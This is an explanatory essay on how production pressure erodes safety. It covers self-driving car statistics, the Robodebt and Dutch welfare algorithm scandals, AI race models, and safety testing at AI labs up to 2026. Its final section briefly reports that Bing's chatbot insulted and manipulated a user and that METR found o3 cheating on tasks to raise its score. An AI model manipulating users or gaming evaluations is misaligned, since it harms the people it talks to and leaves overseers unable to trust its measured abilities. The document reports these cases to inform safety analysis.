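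Several of the researchers worked for Waymo, though they published their methods and much of the underlying data is public. Comparing the cars with human drivers is also difficult because people often do not report minor crashes, while Waymo must report nearly all of its own. The researchers therefore had to estimate how many human crashes were missing. They adjusted for where the cars drove, but could not account for every difference in traffic, weather and time of day. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so beating it does not show that a car drives better than a sober, attentive person.

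Waymo's cars had driven too few miles for the study to show much about deaths. Americans have a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would be expected to have less than one over the distance Waymo covered. By the rule used earlier for the Therac-25, a fleet would need to drive roughly 270 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate was lower than that of human drivers.

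A crash record can also miss hazards that have not yet hurt anyone. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. Waymo's crash results apply only to its own cars, on the roads and with the software it used, so they would not have shown that Cruise's cars were safe in 2023.

### The case for starting early

Human drivers kill many people while companies perfect self-driving cars. In 2018, the year Herzberg died, crashes on American roads killed 36,560 people, and the NTSB told the Senate that most of these crashes could be traced directly to human error.

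In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, compared allowing self-driving cars once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. They modelled many possible futures, varying how quickly people would adopt the cars and how quickly the cars would improve. Over 15 years, early release saved more lives than waiting in nearly all of these futures, sometimes hundreds of thousands more. Over 30 years, it saved more lives in all of them, and the difference could exceed half a million.

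Gains of that size come mostly from better cars, as a simpler calculation shows. If self-driving cars replaced 10 percent of human driving and were 10 percent safer, they would prevent 36,560 × 0.1 × 0.1, or about 366, deaths a year. Releasing them five years early would save about 1,800 lives. Cars that were 90 percent safer would save about 3,300 lives a year for the same amount of driving. Early release therefore saves lives on a large scale only if it makes the cars improve sooner or persuades more people to use them.

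The argument therefore depends on how the public reacts to early crashes. In this example, a scandal that delayed the better cars by seven months would cancel the whole gain from starting five years early. In American Automobile Association surveys, the share of drivers afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63 percent in late 2017 to 73 percent shortly after Herzberg's death. But Waymo continued to expand after California suspended Cruise, so one company's failure does not have to stop the whole industry.

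The cars must also be safer from the beginning, and someone must be able to verify it. Detecting a 10 percent reduction in the death rate with reasonable confidence would take about 24 billion miles of driving, which no company could complete before release. Regulators would have to rely on more frequent events, such as injuries, and assume that deaths fall with them. The cars must also mostly replace human driving, because cheap rides that lead people to travel more could cause more deaths even if each mile were safer.

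Uber's test cars needed human intervention so often that they were very unlikely to be safer than human drivers on their own. They had driven only about 3 million miles by the time of the Tempe crash. At the human rate, the chance of even one death in that distance would have been about 3 percent, though one death is too little evidence for a precise comparison. The need to improve imperfect cars is a good reason to test them on real roads, but Uber could have learned the same things with a second person in each car.

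## Welfare algorithms and ethics teams, 2013–2023

Uber's software misjudged what its sensors had detected. Software can also harm people when it works as its designers intended, if nobody with the power to stop it cares whether it is fair or legal. Australia's government ran such a system from 2015 to 2019.

### Robodebt

The system, which became known as Robodebt, used simple arithmetic to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. Australians on unemployment or student benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, and each fortnight's benefit depended on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office had only annual figures. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains that the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, divided a person's annual earnings by 26, the number of fortnights in a year. If the result was higher than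 the person had reported for a fortnight, the department asked for evidence that the report was correct. Anyone who could not provide it received a demand for repayment.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the financial year, or A$2,000 a fortnight, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. She correctly reports earning nothing in those 13 fortnights. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she seems to have hidden A$13,000. Under a simplified version of the real rules, a fortnightly benefit of A$500 falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. The system therefore calculates that she should have received A$50 a fortnight instead of A$500, and bills her for 13 × A$450, or A$5,850, even though she owes nothing.

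Deanna Amato, whose court case helped to end the robodebt scheme, worked full-time for six months of the year, then claimed a student benefit. Such changes in income were normal, as Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, found when he analysed government records. His article in The Conversation, *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, reports that among people with earnings, fewer than 3 percent of those on youth payments and about 5 percent of those on the main unemployment benefit had a stable income through the year.

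Human Services had good reason to expect errors. In its own 2014 analysis, the department found that just over 95 percent of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Some of the differences may have been small, but the department had previously used averaging only occasionally, usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the result was reliable.

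In principle, people could correct a mistake before it became a debt, but the reviews went back to 2010, so this could mean finding payslips that were several years old. In a 2015 pilot, about 60 percent of recipients did not respond, far more than officials had assumed. The department still expanded the scheme, and by Christmas 2016 it was sending more than 20,000 letters a week, as LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings* reports. It defended the system by pointing out that about 80 percent of the letters from the second half of 2016 had led to a debt, but this proved little, because the system produced a debt whenever somebody failed to disprove the average.

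### The legal advice

The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, asked its lawyers about the idea in 2014. They advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation, and in January 2015 the department told Human Services that the plan would need a new law. Human Services responded by removing the word "averaging" from its description of the plan. In March a Cabinet committee approved a version that said there would be no change to how the government assessed income. The government expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this measure.

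In early 2017, after many reports of false debts, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry. Social Services at first withheld the 2014 advice, then sent it with the false explanation that Human Services had since changed the plan. In March a tribunal ruled in one case that averaging was unlawful, but Human Services neither appealed nor changed course. The Ombudsman reported in April that the system complied with the law. In August 2018 a private law firm sent Social Services a draft opinion on whether averaging was lawful, which the department paid for but never had finalised. Averaging stopped in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, also found against it.

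The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". The Commission found that a drive for savings had put officials under intense pressure, and that it was apparent by the beginning of 2017 that the scheme was probably illegal. Two mothers told the Commission about sons who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, and the Commission was confident that there had been other such deaths. It recommended that the government publish the rules behind automated decisions so that independent experts could check them, and consider a body to audit them.

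The Royal Commission also found that Scott Morrison, the minister for social services in 2015 and later prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled. He knew of advice that the plan needed a new law but did not ask why the proposal no longer mentioned it. RealKM's *Robodebt royal commission findings revealed, individuals referred for criminal prosecution* records that Morrison called the findings against him wrong and unsubstantiated. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues in 2015 and the other by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared Morrison and three officials of corruption, which does not establish that they did their jobs properly.

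Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. Some of them had been overpaid, but averaging could not show it. The government promised to refund the roughly A$751 million it had collected and cancelled the remaining debts. A settlement in 2021 added A$112 million. The Royal Commission then made public thousands of internal documents, which allowed claimants to reopen the case. On 23 June 2026 Beach approved another A$475 million in compensation and up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. In October 2026 Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gave March 2027 as the expected end of the fixed payments of A$1,000 or A$1,750 each. People who want their losses assessed individually must wait until at least mid-2028.

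The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The unlawful debts and the two settlements add up to almost exactly that, so most of the figure is probably money the government was never owed. The settlements total about A$660 million.

Robodebt was neglect, and the officials who hid the legal advice did something worse, because they knew about the problem before the scheme began. They could have waited to claim a debt until they had evidence of what the person earned in each fortnight, such as payslips or an employer's records. This would have taken staff time and cut the promised savings, but the government had no right to savings from false debts. The lawyers advised passing a new law, which would have made income averaging legal but no more accurate.

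### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority also used software to look for overpaid benefits, but a harsh repayment rule caused more of the harm. The authority paid parents a childcare allowance and checked afterwards whether they were entitled to it. In 2013, after news that gangs had been claiming Dutch benefits for people who lived in Bulgaria, politicians demanded tougher checks.

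That year the authority began using a risk model, trained on past applications, to identify new ones that were likely to contain mistakes. The model scored each application between 0 and 1, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the reviewers received no explanation of the scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection regulator found this discriminatory, since foreigners living legally in the Netherlands could receive the allowance too. The government later admitted that a low income also made a review more likely.

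Officials often treated small errors as fraud. If a mother received €10,000 in a year and failed to pay €500 of her own share of the childcare bill, the authority could demand the full €10,000 back. If it decided she had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, it also refused her a normal repayment plan. An early estimate was that about 26,000 parents were wrongly accused between 2005 and 2019, and the government has since recognised more. Many owed tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes.

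Authorities also took more than 1,000 children from these families into care. In 2022, however, the national statistics office compared the families with similar ones and found no sign that the scandal had made children more likely to be taken into care.

As in Australia, a government lawyer had objected. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote in a memo that the agency had treated one group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on it. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and also criticised parliament and the courts. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned on 15 January 2021. His party won the election two months later and he remained prime minister. Palmen became the minister responsible for compensating the families in December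 2024.

It is hard to say how much harm the model caused. The false accusations began eight years before the authority introduced it, and many families came under suspicion because investigators were looking into their childcare agency. Using citizenship in the model probably led to more reviews of immigrant families, and leaving it out would have had almost no downside. But even a parent whom the model had selected fairly would still have faced the rule requiring full repayment. The law allowed the authority and the courts to ask for repayment in proportion to the error instead, as the country's highest administrative court ruled in October 2019.

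### Medical costs as a measure of need

The Australian and Dutch systems harmed people for years before outsiders could prove what was wrong. In the United States, Obermeyer, Powers and two colleagues used one hospital's records to find a serious flaw in a medical algorithm, and showed how to fix most of it. They published the study in 2019 as *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*.

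American hospitals and insurers used an algorithm to choose patients for programmes that gave extra care to people with complicated illnesses. The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than equally ill white patients, partly because they had more trouble getting care. Even accurate cost predictions therefore underestimated how much help Black patients needed.

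The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically considered people for the programme if their scores were in the top 3 percent. At that threshold, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients averaged 3.8. Black patients made up 17.7 percent of those above the threshold. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the Black share to 46.5 percent.

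The researchers told the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The two teams then changed the algorithm to predict a combination of cost and health instead of cost alone. The excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758.

The manufacturer could have discovered the problem earlier, because it already had the data. The fix was also inexpensive, since it needed no new kind of algorithm. The manufacturer had some reason to predict costs, as the programmes were partly meant to save money and the predictions were accurate. The study measured who qualified for help, so it does not show how many of those who missed out became sicker or died. But the industry estimated that tools of this type covered about 200 million Americans a year, and even a small effect on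 each patient would have justified the cost of four researchers many times over.

### Ethics staff at Google and Microsoft

A company can also employ people to look for such problems in its own products. Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's ethical AI team, had already shown how useful this work could be. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini published *Gender Shades*, which tested three companies' software for identifying a person's sex from a photograph. Microsoft's program misidentified the sex of 20.8 percent of darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men. When researchers repeated the test later that year, its error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5 percent.

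In 2020 Gebru and several co-authors warned in a paper that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, used a lot of energy, absorbed prejudice from their training data and could mislead people with fluent text. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She asked who had objected and why, and said that if Google would not meet her conditions, she would agree a date to leave. In December Google told her that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

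Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, wrote that she had submitted the paper a day before its deadline, though reviewers needed two weeks, and that it left out research on making models more efficient and less biased. Her colleagues replied that Google often approved papers at a day's notice. In February 2021 Google fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, and accused her of moving confidential files outside the company. Three months later Google said it would double its responsible AI staff to 200.

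Microsoft cut its ethics and society team in March 2023, during a round of 10,000 layoffs. The team helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. According to the newsletter Platformer, it had about 30 members in 2020 and seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. A recording obtained by Platformer provides direct evidence of production pressure. In it, a Microsoft executive explained the reorganisation to staff by saying that the company's leaders wanted to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. Microsoft replied that it still had a central Office of Responsible AI and that over six years it had increased the number of people doing such work across the company.

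Neither case shows that users were harmed. Gebru's co-authors published the paper in March 2021, and the dispute at Google made it famous, so its warnings reached the public. Google released no chatbot to the general public until 2023. Its treatment of Gebru may have made other employees less willing to criticise its products, but nobody has measured that. Harm is also hard to establish when safety researchers leave frontier labs, because a departure may reveal a disagreement but not which hazard went unaddressed.

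The Microsoft case comes closer to a specific harm. Before the company launched an image generator, its ethics team warned that the tool could imitate living artists and threaten their incomes. Microsoft's researchers suggested blocking prompts that contained the artists' names. Employees told Platformer that the company began testing the product in some countries without blocking the names, while Microsoft said it had changed the tool to address the team's concerns. An artist who wanted to trace a loss to that decision would have to show that customers had used the tool to replace her work, and that blocking her name would have stopped them.

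## Why competitors may cut safety: models of a technology race, 2013–2021

Microsoft's leaders wanted to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly, and speed matters more to a company when a rival might reach those customers first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of such a race, in which teams can make a disaster likely even though they all want to avoid it.

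### A race between AI teams

In one model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

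Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the runner-up has two options:

- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability *s*, which the runner-up values at 1 − *e*, so this option is worth *s*(1 − *e*).
- It can overtake the leader by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Its own success is worth 1, so this option is worth almost *s* − Δ.

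Overtaking pays if

*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of only Δ/*e*, its lead divided by the enmity. If the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can maintain complete safety.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60 percent. The runner-up then gains nothing by overtaking, because cutting its safety to 0.2 to do so is worth 0.2, the same as letting the leader win (0.4 × 0.5). If the enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80 percent. The leader wins in both cases, but it has to give up most of its precautions to keep the runner-up from overtaking it by giving up more.

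Amodei has said that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests that their leads are small, but nobody knows how to convert months into the model's units.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum. A high maximum means that skill matters a lot compared with risk-taking. If the maximum is 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

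| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

More teams usually mean more danger. When capabilities are public, the danger rises because the top two teams are likely to be closer together. The average lead is a third of the maximum capability with two teams and a sixth with five. More teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. At a maximum capability of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks in that situation and the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak.

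The teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, takes risks it would not take if it didn't know. Armstrong and colleagues' results are more mixed than their abstract, which concludes that more information increases the danger. At an enmity of 0.5, the teams in the table are safer when they know everyone's capability than when they know only their own.

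### When safety pays

Drug companies also race to be first, but they do not usually compete by abandoning safety tests. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), the OpenAI researchers Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote that the most plausible reason was that unsafe drugs cost their makers a lot through lost sales, lawsuits and regulation. They doubted that the same pressures were strong enough in AI.

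Customers reward safety only if they can recognise it. Few buyers can judge whether a neural network is safe, and even its developer may not be able to predict how it will fail. Waiting to see which systems cause accidents is a poor way to identify one that could cause a catastrophe. Some of the people harmed are not customers. When a court buys software to predict which defendants will reoffend, the software's mistakes harm the defendants.

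Regulation can make up for these weaknesses, but regulators also need to understand the technology, or their rules will be too strict or too lax. AI companies can also move to countries with looser rules. If one company suddenly gained a lead worth years of progress, customers, courts and regulators might all respond too late.

Companies may then do better by cooperating on safety while still competing on everything else. Askell and colleagues analyse this as a game in which each company either maintains its safety work or cuts it. Suppose the results are worth the following to a company:

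| | Rival maintains safety | Rival cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| **Company maintains safety** | 10 | 2 |
| **Company cuts safety** | 8 | 4 |

If *p* is the chance that the rival maintains safety, the company should do the same when

10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) > 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or *p* > 0.5.

The outcome therefore depends on trust. But if a company that cut safety alone would gain 12 instead of 8, it would do better to cut whatever its rival did, and each company would end up with 4 when it could have had 10. A fine of 3 for cutting safety would solve this problem. If the rival maintained safety, a company would then get 10 for maintaining it and 9 for cutting it; if the rival cut safety, it would get 2 for maintaining it and 1 for cutting it.

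Askell and colleagues name five things that encourage cooperation: greater trust and a favourable change to each of the four numbers in the table. In 2018, OpenAI promised that if a careful rival was close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), it would stop competing with that rival and help it instead. This promise could raise trust if other companies believed it.

An industry can also police itself, with mixed results. American nuclear operators have an institute that inspects their plants and shares good practice, and chemical companies have a programme called Responsible Care. Askell and colleagues report that people generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, possibly because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can punish offenders.

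### Damages that a company cannot pay

The threat of lawsuits gives a company less reason to be careful when it could cause more harm than it can pay for. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. He will treat the accident as if it would cost $30,000, because he cannot pay more. Similarly, an electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage.

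Suppose a $5 million precaution would cut the chance of a $1 billion accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. It prevents $10 million of expected harm, so it is worth buying. But a company that must pay for any accident it causes can lose no more than its assets. If it has $300 million, the precaution saves it only 1 percent of that, or $3 million, so it will not buy the precaution.

Shavell shows that a negligence rule works better here, because a company that takes proper care owes nothing. Without the precaution, the same company expects to pay 2 percent of $300 million, or $6 million, so spending $5 million to avoid that liability makes sense. But a company with only $200 million would still leave the precaution out, because it would save only $4 million. The rule also requires a court to know what proper care was, which is harder for a new kind of AI system than for a boiler.

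Governments could require companies to buy insurance against the full harm they might cause. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that this tends to improve safety when insurers can observe how careful a company is, but makes it worse when they cannot. A fully insured company whose premium doesn't depend on its staff training has little financial reason to train its staff well. Governments could also make parent companies liable, set safety rules directly or threaten managers with prison. Each has drawbacks, and Shavell suggests a combination would probably work best.

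A large AI company can afford to compensate most individual victims, so this problem matters mainly for catastrophes. Boeing survived the cost of the 737 MAX's grounding, which suggests that its carelessness did not come from a shortage of assets.

### Are the assumptions realistic?

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that precautions always slow a team down, but in practice skipping them can cause longer delays. After Uber removed the second operator from its self-driving test cars, the Tempe crash stopped its road tests for nine months. If skipping a test saves one month but carries a one-in-five chance of a nine-month shutdown, the expected delay is 1.8 months, so a company in a hurry should run the test.

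Still, Askell and colleagues need to assume only that safety work adds less speed than other uses of the money. A company under pressure would then keep the safety work its product needs to function and cut the rest. It would be most tempted to cut protection against rare disasters and against harm to strangers.

The model also has a single winner. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that this may be wrong for AI, since companies that arrive later can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait for the rules to become clear. According to Lawfare, AI products have few network effects. These effects make a product such as a telephone network more useful as more people join, which helps the first company keep its customers. The race may also have no finish line, only a lead that companies keep trying to hold, which could still make them hurry if the gap between them was small.

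A company that would still do well in second place loses less if its rival wins, so its enmity in the model is lower. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.2, the leader can choose complete safety. The danger therefore depends heavily on whether the companies believe second place is worth having, and a mistaken belief that it is worthless would be as dangerous as a correct one.

The third doubtful assumption is that a disaster is equally bad for every team. A disaster might mostly hurt the company that caused it, as when California suspended Cruise while Waymo kept expanding. If a team values a rival's disaster at 0.5 instead of 0, with the lead still at 0.2 and enmity at 0.5, the runner-up is more willing to let the leader take the risks. The leader can therefore raise its safety level from 0.4 to 0.7, which cuts the risk of disaster from 60 to 30 percent.

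But much of the harm might fall on people outside the race. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) gives the example of cyberweapons that the US government developed and criminals then stole, endangering people around the world. If outsiders bore so much of the harm that every team valued a disaster at 0.5, no matter which team caused it, the leader's safety level would fall to 0.2 and the risk of disaster would rise to 80 percent. The original model omits outsiders, so it may understate the danger to them.

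### Airline profits and accidents

Airlines offer a way to check whether financial pressure reduces safety, because they compete hard and cannot easily hide a crash. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each year's accidents with the previous year's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs. Using the previous year's margin matters because an accident can itself reduce profits.

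An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with about 7.4 percent fewer accidents. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that would mean a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The main estimate narrowly missed statistical significance, but the link was stronger and clearer when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years. The link is therefore unlikely to exist simply because some airlines had managers who were good at both profits and safety.

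The effect was strongest for smaller airlines, and Rose found no clear effect for the largest. She suggests that regulators may have watched the largest airlines more closely, or that these airlines could borrow more easily when money was short.

Rose's results are better evidence about how financial hardship affects airline safety than about how competition does. The United States stopped controlling air fares and routes in 1978. Under the old system, airlines could not compete on price and so competed on service, and Rose describes the fear that safety had depended on this system. She found no rise in accident risk after the change, but federal safety rules remained in force, so her data cannot show what competition would do without them.

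A later study found a more complicated link between profits and safety. Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University examined 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* reports that airlines were safest when their results were far above or far below their own financial targets. For every 10 percent that an airline's results differed from its target, the likelihood of an accident fell by 7 percent.

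Airlines close to a target may have cut back on safety to reach it, probably without consciously deciding to. Rose found more accidents after years of low profits, while Madsen found fewer when results were far below target. Both could be right, because an airline whose margins are always thin may still be close to the target it has set itself. If so, production pressure would be worst at a company that thinks it can reach its target with a little more effort, as a lab just behind its rival might think it can catch up.

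### Talk of a race

Believing in a race can also help to create one. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that talk of a race, as well as an actual race, could encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. In the earlier game between two companies, a company that thinks its rival has a 60 percent chance of maintaining safety does better to maintain its own. If a speech about ruthless competitors lowers that estimate to 40 percent, the company does better to cut safety, even though nothing else has changed. Its rival may notice and cut safety too.

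The atomic bomb is the best-known example of a mistaken race. American scientists hurried partly because they feared that Nazi Germany would build one first, but Germany never came close. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), experts in two earlier generations wrongly believed they were in a race and later regretted rushing. It adds that such mistakes are especially likely with software, because a rival's progress is harder to verify than with traditional weapons. The bomb's builders could not have known in 1942 how far behind Germany was, but they had less excuse by July 1945, when they tested the bomb two months after Germany surrendered.

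Some people also profit from talk of a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on research that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, describes technology companies promoting the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. In an essay opposing AI safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk of all. His interest in lighter rules is a reason to check such claims carefully, though a race can exist even if its participants exaggerate it.

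Contributors to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) disagree about the danger of racing. Kreps argues that faster development could be more stable, while another contributor warns that unbridled competition invites disaster. Moving quickly has some appeal if the most dangerous period is the uncertain one before anybody has AGI. But it helps only if the winner can control what it has built, and in *Racing to the Precipice* a close race makes that control less likely.

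## Safety promises, staff and testing time at AI labs, 2022–2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and other technology companies hurried to respond. Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI with early access to its models, added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, on 7 February 2023. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge, "I want people to know that we made them dance," referring to Google.

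Bing's chatbot insulted users and urged a New York Times columnist to leave his wife. Within ten days of the chatbot's launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five questions each, because its replies became confused in long ones. Microsoft could have discovered the problem sooner, because it had already been testing an early version in India, where a user complained about the chatbot's insults on the company's support forum in November 2022.

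Microsoft had also skipped a safety check. It and OpenAI shared a Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review major releases. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. Microsoft denied this, then confirmed that it had run small tests of an early version before the board reviewed them. According to an Atlantic article summarised in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, OpenAI's directors also found that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had not been open with them about a breach of the safety board's procedures. Microsoft's admission is better evidence of a safety lapse than a staff complaint would be. But nobody knows whether a review would have caught the insults, which are not known to have caused serious harm.

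Google had built similar chatbots and held them back. In January 2023 the New York Times described an internal Google presentation with plans to approve AI products faster and "recalibrate" how much risk the company would accept. Google said it was still testing its AI to make sure it was helpful and safe. It opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public in March. Bloomberg then reported that employees had called Bard a pathological liar in internal messages, and that Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, had overruled reviewers who thought it was not ready. Gennai replied that she had added risks to the reviewers' list and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited experiment with extra safeguards. Google had decided to accept more risk, as the presentation shows, but the dispute over the review is evidence only that some employees thought it had accepted too much.

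### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out, within four years, how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had already secured. Such research needs a lot of computing because researchers have to train and test models.

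The promise was smaller than it may sound, because it covered a fifth of the computing capacity OpenAI had in 2023, not a fifth of what it added later. OpenAI has since reported that its capacity was about 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2 percent of its 2025 capacity. If OpenAI meant to spread one year's worth of that computing over four years, the team's share in 2025 would have been about half a percent. But "secured" may have included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, which would make the promise larger.

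Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never come close to getting 20 percent. About half a dozen anonymous sources told the magazine that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. Leike had said something similar under his own name when he resigned that month, writing that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities. He complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

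Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had "a lot more to do" and said the company was committed to doing it. Sutskever had resigned too, and OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team less than a year after creating it. The company said it would move the team's remaining members into its other research groups.

OpenAI never published figures showing how much computing power the team received. But the named leader's account agrees with the anonymous ones, so the team probably did less safety research than OpenAI had promised to support. OpenAI as a whole may still have expanded its safety research, though by less than it had promised.

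More safety researchers left OpenAI that summer. Kokotajlo, who had resigned in April, estimated in Fortune (2024) that the number of people there working on the long-term dangers of very powerful AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. His estimate leaves out people who worked on the safety of existing products.

Vox revealed in May 2024 that OpenAI had required departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, or lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign. Altman said he was embarrassed by the rule and that OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares, and the company released former employees from the agreements. Because of the rule, the silence of staff who left before 2024 is poor evidence that they were satisfied.

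Some people who left OpenAI raised concerns about the industry more than about the company's own conduct. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for highly capable AI, left in October 2024. He wrote that no frontier lab was ready, and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. Steven Adler, whose departure Fortune (2025) covered, called the race to build artificial general intelligence a very risky gamble. His argument, which would apply even if OpenAI had kept every promise it made, was that rivals that cut corners could pressure a lab that wanted to be careful into hurrying.

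### Months, weeks and days of testing

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In between, it spent six months testing the model and training it to behave more safely. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the main tests of GPT-4o, a later model, into one week, and had invited staff to a launch party before knowing the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch was stressful for its teams.

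The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some testers had less than a week to check OpenAI's next major model, o3. One of the eight people familiar with the company's testing who spoke to the newspaper said the tests had been more thorough when the technology mattered less. OpenAI replied that automated tests and other efficiencies had shortened the process. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company balanced speed and thoroughness well.

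OpenAI's reply is reasonable for some kinds of test. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts at a certain type of question, testers need about 3,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, by the rule used earlier for the Therac-25. A person might need weeks to ask 3,000 questions and read the answers, while software could do it in an afternoon. But the software can test only for dangers that somebody has already thought of, and faster computers don't give people more time to invent new kinds of test. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities came to light only two months into testing.

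The paper's sources also complained that OpenAI sometimes tested an earlier version of a model instead of the one it released, a problem that automation does not fix. The company said the versions were basically identical. If so, the practice did no harm, but outsiders could not check.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to o3 for about three weeks before publishing a report on it. METR cautioned that it had tested the model in a relatively short time and with only simple supporting software, so the model might be capable of more than the tests showed. Even so, it found o3 cheating on some tasks to get a higher score. Three weeks is longer than the "days" reported in the press, so that figure did not apply to every tester. But METR's caution supports the broader claim that outside testers wanted more time than they got.

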